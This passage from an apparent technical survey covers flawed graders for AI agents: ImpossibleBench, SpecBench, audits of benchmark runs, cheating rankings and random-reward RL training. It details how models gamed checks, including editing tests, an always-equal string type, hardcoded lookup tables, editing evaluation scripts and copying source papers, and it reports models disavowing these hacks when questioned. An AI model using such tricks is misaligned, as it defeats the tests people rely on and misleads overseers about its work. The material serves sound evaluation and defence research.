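| Attempts | Score | Quality at ρ = 0.7 | Quality at ρ = 0.3 | Quality at ρ = 0 | Gap at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 | 0 | 2.27 |

With 16 attempts and ρ = 0.3, the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and quality by 0.53. With an uninformative grader (ρ = 0), quality doesn't rise however many attempts the agent makes. Scores are also hard to compare between agents that make different numbers of attempts. At ρ = 0, an agent with 100 attempts outscores an equally good agent with four by about 1.5 standard deviations.

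The same thing happens with a pass/fail grader when an agent retries until it passes. The lenient grader from the earlier example passes 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. With this grader, an agent that does good work 20% of the time passes 66% of tasks on the first attempt. Allowing up to three independent attempts raises its pass rate by 30 points, to 96%, but raises the share of final outputs that are good by only 6 points, to 26%.

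In both calculations, extra effort still improves quality a little as long as the grader is informative. This assumes that the grader is equally informative about every output. A team would normally measure ρ on ordinary outputs, but a search for high scores turns up unusual ones. Suppose one attempt in a hundred uses a trick that earns the highest possible score for a worthless patch. A team that inspects 50 outputs has a 61% chance of not seeing the trick. An agent that keeps the best of 16 attempts submits it 15% of the time, and one that keeps the best of 100 submits it 63% of the time. Beyond some point, extra effort lowers quality while the score keeps rising.

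### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the grader wrong on purpose. It takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the task descriptions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. A correct program fails both versions, so only a program that violates the description can pass.

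Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran the original repair and an empty patch against the new tests and dropped every task where either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They also used 103 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, without this check because the puzzles have no standard solutions. The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description.

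GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed 50% and 49% of the conflicting tasks. The models got far fewer undeserved passes on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off version.

These pass rates are false-positive rates. Testing the same SWE-bench graders with only empty patches would have given a false-positive rate of zero, because the researchers had dropped every task on which an empty patch passed.

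Some agents edited the tests, while others kept the tests and wrote code that could meet contradictory requirements. In one case, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 defined a type of value that counts as equal to any string. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a function so it would return one answer on the first call and a different one on the second. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their undeserved passes, according to a classification by Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

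The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the agent had another way out.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
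| Option to stop and call a human | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human | SWE-bench, conflicting | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to call a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut undeserved passes to almost zero for the models Zhong and colleagues tried it on, but those models then solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss. They could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code that detects a particular test and returns the expected result.

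The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much extra attempts increase undeserved passes. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. On the conflicting tasks, it raised the rate of undeserved passes from 33% to 38%.

These rates are closer to a measure of what an agent does when honest work keeps failing. They don't estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists and is often easier. Some of the passes may also come from a misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool prefer a new setting over an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated one. The agent did what the test required and called this "backward compatibility". It may have invented a justification or misread the task, and the grader is wrong either way. An LLM monitor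 that read the transcript accepted the explanation. On the SWE-bench tasks, such monitors caught only 42 to 65% of the undeserved passes, compared with 86 to 89% on the puzzles.

### Correct tests that cover too little

Few teams use tests that contradict the task. More often, each test is correct but the tests together leave out some of what the task requires. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps using two sets of tests for each task. The agent sees one set and works to pass it. The researchers keep the other set hidden and use it as the independent measure.

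The 30 tasks ask for whole programs, from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test runs one query that does all three. The description tells the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference program passes both sets. The measure is

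Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, with several other models. An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and decided which version of the code to develop further. Nearly all combinations came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the outer program.

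The largest gaps were on tasks with large reference programs. The worst gap was 21 points when the reference program was under 10,000 lines and 100 points when it was over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks have features that are hard to combine, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

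More effort did not reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for some agents it rose in the later steps. The gap at the 90th percentile often rose too. In one run, Codex was building a compiler to translate C code into machine instructions. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program kept it because it kept whichever version had the higher visible score. This is the same failure as the one-in-a-hundred trick in the calculation above, but with a real agent.

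Such tricks were rare in the programs the researchers examined. More often, an agent had written pieces of code that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

A positive gap is weak evidence that an agent tried to cheat, though Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking. A hidden test that combines three features is harder than a visible test of one, so an honest programmer with limited skill would also have a gap. This may be why weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

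One of their experiments helps to separate a lack of skill from a lack of feedback by adding tests of combined features to the visible set and leaving the hidden set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, so better tests evidently fix only part of the problem.

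### When the agent can edit its own grader

On many machine-learning tasks, the grader is a script in the same folder as the agent's code, so an agent that can edit its code can also edit the grader. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had earned impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task set-up. When METR's staff asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them.

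*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a controlled test of this situation. An agent has to improve a model that predicts credit risk, classifies images or recognises the sentiment of a sentence. The agent can get a false score either by changing the evaluation script or by letting the model train on the test data. The researchers logged every edit and every file the program opened, and they ran the tasks under four sets of protections. When they locked the evaluation, the score came from an untouched copy of the script outside the agent's folder.

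First, a scripted attacker tried both methods in 120 runs per condition with each language model. Then ordinary agents, which were told to improve the metric but weren't told to cheat, did 240 runs per condition with each model.

| Protection | Scripted attacker changes the evaluation | Scripted attacker uses test data | Ordinary agents' runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
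| Evaluation locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one method and had no effect on the other. The ordinary agents never opened the test data during training, but they tried to change the evaluation in half of their runs. Locking the evaluation made these runs 25 to 31% longer. The detectors never flagged the negative control, an agent that changes nothing.

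The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and already old in 2026. Each of two agent designs accounted for half of the runs, so a rate of exactly 50% with both models may reflect a difference between the designs. The results for the protections are more useful because they don't depend on how often an agent tries to cheat. The scripted attacker tried every time, and a locked script stopped it from changing the score.

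### An audit of 2,385 existing runs

Controlled experiments can show what agents do with a deliberately broken grader, but not how often ordinary benchmark scores are undeserved. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* looks for undeserved scores in the records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Its audit tool, HackDetect, gives selected parts of each record to an LLM judge, which looks for evidence that the run earned its points through a shortcut. A program then checks that all the evidence the judge cites appears in the record. Claude Opus 4.8 was the agent in most runs, and GPT-5.5 was the judge.

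The audit's highest rate of misleading scores was in Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where 331 of the 494 passing runs (67%) had one. The agents had mostly found the research paper behind the question and copied its solution. There were 960 Frontier Science runs in total, so about a third of them earned an undeserved pass.

HackDetect is also a grader with known errors. On 53 human-labeled runs from this set, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Adjusting for these errors with the pass-rate formula raises the estimated share of copying among passing runs from 67% to about 84%, but 12 genuine solutions are too few to make this correction reliable.

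AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, has a similar headline figure: 24 out of 36 tasks had loopholes, whether or not the agent used them. One of the 24 tasks was to write a fast sorting program, which the grader timed five times on the same numbers. An agent could have stored the sorted list after the first trial and reused it, but the agent in the audit wrote a genuine sorting program. In the sorting-network task, an agent did use the loophole, by handing in a published answer.

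In each of the other groups, at most 21.7% of runs were positive. Five of these groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates overstate the problem for the benchmarks as a whole. Another five groups, with a total of 820 runs, had no positive cases.

To measure how much a shortcut is worth, the paper defines a gap

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. This differs from SpecBench's Δ, which compares two sets of tests on the same program. The audit could calculate G for five cases.

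| Case | Source of the undeserved points | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, chapter summary | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, grading loophole | The agent exploited a gap in the evaluation code | 0.86 |
| EdgeBench, repeated feedback | The agent worked out hidden targets from its error reports | 0.84 |
| MLS-Bench, causal discovery | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.62 |
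| Frontier Science | The agent copied from the source paper | 0.45 |

The agent in the EdgeBench feedback case needed more than 400 submissions to work out the targets. Each submission revealed a little about the answer, so the grader failed because of the number of attempts. In the causal-discovery case, the task was to infer from data which variables influence which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent assumed this order and raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without inferring any direction of influence.

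The empty submission is different because the agent didn't exploit anything. It read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise, then stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's own check marked the submission as invalid, but the grader gave it a perfect score. A team that looked only for suspicious behaviour would find none in this run, but sending the grader an empty file would have revealed the fault immediately.

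The range from 0.45 to 1.00 describes how bad a fault can be once someone has found it, and is not an average. The auditors constructed the MLS-Bench case as a probe, and EdgeBench's developers reported the two EdgeBench cases from their work building the benchmark. The Frontier Science gap is less controlled than the others because it compares runs that closely matched the source paper (average 0.850) with the remaining runs (average 0.403). An agent that is good at finding papers may be good at other things too, so some of that gap may be real ability.

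### Low rates in ordinary evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating and found far less. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST adds that only the evaluator's intent matters. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that anything is wrong.

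CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, as when models found walkthroughs of security challenges online. In grader gaming, it exploits the scoring, as when models disabled the checks inside a unit test. The table gives the share of records in which cheating produced a successful solution. The figures are lower limits because the search may have missed cases.

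| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The CVE-Bench cases also show why the definition doesn't refer to rules. The task was to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but some models instead overloaded the server until it crashed. The grader counted the crash as a successful attack.

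NIST notes that internet access is a common cause of contamination because it can let an agent look up how people solved the original problem. Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers. Performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks.

Other reviews also found little exploitation of the grader. The OWE-Bench reviewers went through 2,912 trials and set eight scores (0.3%) to zero, which changed no agent's rank. A study of AutoResearch agents found no deliberate exploitation of the judge when the agents never saw the rubric. This fits the ImpossibleBench result from hiding the tests, since an agent can't easily tailor its work to criteria it can't see. However, hiding the rubric doesn't stop a grader from rewarding empty files.

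The rate of hacking also depends on the type of task. A September 2026 study found hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks under ordinary instructions, and in 2.9% on narrow ones.

The low rates in the benchmark reviews don't contradict the high rates in the controlled experiments. An experiment that gives every task a broken grader should find more undeserved passes than a review of benchmarks on which most graders work. The low rates are reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers can detect undeserved passes. An LLM monitor that catches half of them, as on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench, would report half the true rate, and a review that looks only for suspicious actions would miss all the passes that agents earn by doing nothing.

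### Which models do it most

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition than CAISI. It counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and the action is either outside the task's scope or banned by the rules. The institute gave five models 475 runs each on security tasks that required finding a hidden string of text. All five cheated, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

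CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally had more undeserved passes, and SpecBench found that they had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because they measure different things. An undeserved pass in ImpossibleBench takes skill, since the agent has to defeat a test that contradicts itself. SpecBench's gap also includes plain failures to write working software, which are more common in weak models. AISI's count comes closest to measuring willingness to cheat. That willingness probably depends more on training than on ability, as AISI's researchers also suspect.

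Two rankings from late 2026 show much larger differences between developers. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. The CheatBench figures below come from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, the security company Gray Swan published the other ranking on 1 December, based on how often agents in 25 scenarios exploited weaknesses in a scoring system instead of doing the task.

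| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | – |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |
| Grok (4.7 in Gray Swan's test) | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini (3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test) | 75% | 62.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the two sets of scenarios differ, and the versions of Grok and Gemini may differ too. In both columns, though, Claude Opus 5.5 takes shortcuts far less often than Grok or Gemini. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes limits this behaviour.

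Differences of this size can distort a leaderboard even if the benchmark has few loopholes. Suppose two models can each solve half of a benchmark's tasks, 20% of the tasks they can't solve have a usable loophole, and neither model uses loopholes on tasks it can solve. A model that exploits 75% of the loopholes in its unsolved tasks scores 57.5%, and one that exploits 11% scores 51.1%. The gap of more than six points comes entirely from how often each model exploits loopholes. NIST also points out that a benchmark with loopholes unfairly penalises models that stick to the intended task.

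## Training on rewards that carry no information

Training on a grader's scores changes the model, whereas retrying until a patch passes does not. The grader's faults can therefore affect everything the trained model later produces. In an extreme test of this, the grader scored every answer by coin flip, yet some models trained on those scores gained more than 20 points on a standard mathematics benchmark.

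### How a grade changes a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on the verdicts of an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model writes several answers, for example eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
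3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Before the division, each passing answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, as they do when the grader passes everything, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

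A coin-flip grader does change the model, because it rewards some answers in a group and penalises others. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that each answer's average advantage is zero, since it is as likely to be rewarded as penalised. This holds even if the model is usually right, because most of the penalised answers are then correct, as are most of the rewarded ones. On average the updates should cancel, and the model should drift without getting better.

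### Why the sign of J matters

Rad and colleagues extend this reasoning to graders that are partly informative. With rewards of 1 and 0, Youden's index (J = TPR − FPR) is also the difference in average reward between a good answer and a bad one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. If the model answers a question wrongly with probability p, then in the simplest version of their theory

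dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Since η, σ and the squared terms are positive, the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At J = 0, p has no systematic trend. A small positive J slows learning without changing where it ends, which the paper summarises as "rate, not fate".

To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly corrupted the test results. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

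| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory, with hardly any improvement at J = 0 and a collapse just below it. The collapse may be partly an artefact, because the training software gave zero reward to answers that ran past the length limit. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker, because the runs with noisier rewards ended at lower accuracies and 1,410 training steps were too few to show whether they would have caught up.

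The theory also assumes that each update is small and that the answers in each group are newly sampled from the current version of the model. The model must sometimes answer correctly, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is often added to GRPO, the share of wrong answers settles at an intermediate level instead.

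The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader's errors are random among correct answers and among wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. As a model uses the word more often, the grader passes more of its wrong answers, so a J measured before training is soon out of date.

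Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully predict how training turns out. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped (J = 0.2), close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped (J = 0.4).

### Coin flips that raised a benchmark score

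Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. The first rewarded responses that matched the correct answer, the second those that matched the most common of 64 answers from the model before this training, the third those that matched an answer known to be wrong, the fourth those chosen by a coin flip, and the fifth those that contained a boxed answer of any kind. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%, and on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

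| Reward for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero gave no gain, as expected when every answer gets the same reward.

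The wrong-answer reward looks even stranger, since J is negative for a grader that passes only wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why it could help. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. The model also had to finish its reasoning and state a result in a form the grader could parse to match any answer.

The gains did not carry over to most other models. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and made some of them worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that test, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better.

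### Did clipping amplify an existing habit?

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in plain language. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the total gain in accuracy.

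They also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so the habit helps only models that are good at it.

According to the February 2026 version of Shao and colleagues' paper, coin-flip rewards favour the habit because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Once a word's probability has risen more than about 20% above its earlier value, the algorithm ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies penalties. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores penalties that would lower it further but still applies rewards. With coin-flip rewards, clipping therefore pulls probabilities back towards their earlier values.

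Clipping can only push very likely words up, so over many steps the model's strongest habits get stronger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes the word down. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly balance.

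When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the use of code did not consistently increase and accuracy rose or fell by chance. With the same model and reward, Chen and colleagues found instead that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words and calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to an update than the ordinary contribution. This difference in size is not decisive, because the ordinary contribution averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias from clipping can add up. The conflicting experiments are a stronger reason to doubt that clipping is the whole explanation.

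### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems without seeing their endings. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any.

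Memorised answers could make random rewards look effective. A model that has seen the answers already gives them a high probability, so anything that makes likely words even more likely would also help it recall them. This explanation is compatible with clipping, which Wu and colleagues use as the mechanism.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance quickly collapsed. But besides being new, these problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they are long calculations with decimal answers, so a habit that helps with worded problems might not help with them.

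*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen2.5 for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that recall caused the improvement, so the result adds little independent support for that explanation.

Part of the gain also came from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions were put in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from training was the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims training improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

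### Do random rewards help only strong models?

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the strength of the model relative to the difficulty of the questions. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training on random rewards, before training became unstable and accuracy fell. The larger QwQ-32B improved on AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have been exposed to the test, did not show similar gains, so exposure is evidently not enough to produce them. The Llama result is weaker evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

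One theory of training on random rewards measures how much reward, relative to the group average, correct answers lose when a coin flip replaces the answer key. If c of G answers are correct, their expected total loss is c × (G − c)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so it is smaller for a strong model. But a perfect grader would have given the correct answers exactly this amount, so with the coin flip they receive zero on average. The theory can therefore explain why training is smoother for strong models, but not why they improve.

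### A probe with random rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (late 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues separated the model's strength from the answers it trains on. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published it at many points in its training. One version came from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, which uses more curated and task-focused data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same coin-flip rewards, 16 times each, and were tested on synthetic school-level word problems.

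| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version improved more than the earlier one when both were trained on the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. Memorised test questions can't either, because the problems were synthetic, though the later version may already have been trained on similar ones.

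The 80% result is misleading because that run gained 66.5 points while the other 15 in its group gained only about 0.4 points on average. In the last row, the other 15 gained almost 12 points on average, so the improvement there did not depend on one lucky run. The theory's zero average applies to each update and doesn't guarantee that accuracy stays the same, especially for a model that starts at 13.5% and has far more room to rise than to fall.

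Another experiment replaced the questions with random strings of text. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, training on random rewards raised the accuracy of a later version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The model saw no real problems in either condition, so it could not have learned to solve problems from the questions. The instruction seems to have prompted a way of answering that training then reinforced by chance in some runs.

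Mao and colleagues describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. Early versions hardly improve even with correct rewards. Later versions improve with correct rewards but not much with random ones. From mid-training onwards, some runs also improve a lot with random rewards. They conclude that random-reward training can measure what a model is close to being able to do. But the best of many runs is a doubtful measure of this, because choosing it requires the correct answers, which the training did not use.

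These experiments suggest that random rewards help when a small change in behaviour is enough to raise the score. Depending on the model and the test, the change could be switching to code, formatting answers better, or recalling a memorised solution. It is still unclear how random rewards cause the change, and clipping may matter in some setups but not in others. None of the explanations requires the model to have learned any mathematics from the reward.

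### A leaky test suite that looked harmless

Real graders rarely score at random. More often, they have gaps that let particular wrong answers through every time, and these errors don't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how such gaps affect training, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance.

The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. One arm used the original tests as the grader, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both arms used the same tasks and random seeds and ran for 400 training steps. The study then scored both arms on held-out tasks with the larger test set.

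The arm with the larger test set finished only 0.20 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74), well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as negligible. During training, though, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, so a team watching only the training reward would have seen progress that did not appear on the held-out tasks.

Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. Of these, 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%, and the rest had failed because of faults in the tests. With two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45.4% and 62.8%. The original tests had therefore often rewarded buggy code, even though the average result looked harmless. This audit was exploratory, unlike the held-out comparison.

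Rewarding these bugs apparently did not teach the model to produce more of them. Their share was as high in the first steps as later in training, and the untrained models made the same mistakes. In the "python" experiment, by contrast, the model found a trigger that worked on every question. Each gap in MBPP accepts a particular mistake on a particular task, so there may have been no general trick to learn. The result covers only small models and short training runs, and a stronger model might find a general trick.

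Zhang took 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with more such answers also produced more false rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). A team could use this check before training to find the tasks whose tests most need repair.

### Random rewards as a control

Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 26.0 points on MATH-500 from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a published method that uses a single question with a correct answer. Rewards assigned by coin flip produced a gain only 4.6 points smaller, and with 500 test questions, a difference of that size is within the range of chance. Without the coin-flip result, a team testing the method would probably credit it with all 26 points.

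A random-reward arm prevents this mistake. It uses the same model, questions, number of steps and settings as the main arm, but its rewards have no connection to the answers. A constant reward wouldn't work, because it leaves the model unchanged. A team could shuffle the real rewards among the answers to each question to match the real reward as closely as possible. This keeps the number of rewarded answers the same and removes only the information about which ones earned them.

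The difference between the two arms estimates how much the reward's information contributed. For correct rewards on MATH-500, it is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the total gain. Random-reward results vary widely, so the team should run the control several times and report the average rather than the best result. The size of the effect also depends on the model, so Shao and colleagues advise testing any new reward on more than one model family.

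A random-reward arm can't show that a reward measures the intended quality. Training on a leaky test suite could easily beat training on random rewards even if the suite still rewarded buggy code, which is why Zhang needed a second set of tests and an audit. Both arms in Zhang's comparison improved on the untrained model, but because there was no random-reward arm, it is unknown how much of that improvement either set of tests produced.

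## How the six tests compare, and how to build one

The experiments so far follow six designs. Each changes one part of the process that turns an agent's work into a score, so it can expose faults only in that part.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What a bad result proves | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless text sent to an LLM judge | The text | The judge and its prompt | The judge passes that kind of text | Whether it passes other kinds |
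| Do-nothing or exploit-seeking agent | The agent | The tasks and the grader | Points are available without the work | Whether a better auditor would find more |
| False reports or edited data | The truth of the result, or the evidence for it | The form of the report, or the question and answer key | The score doesn't follow the truth | Whether the grader misses other falsehoods |
| Broken graders | The grader | The agents' outputs and the team's checks | The checks accept a useless grader | Whether the real grader works |
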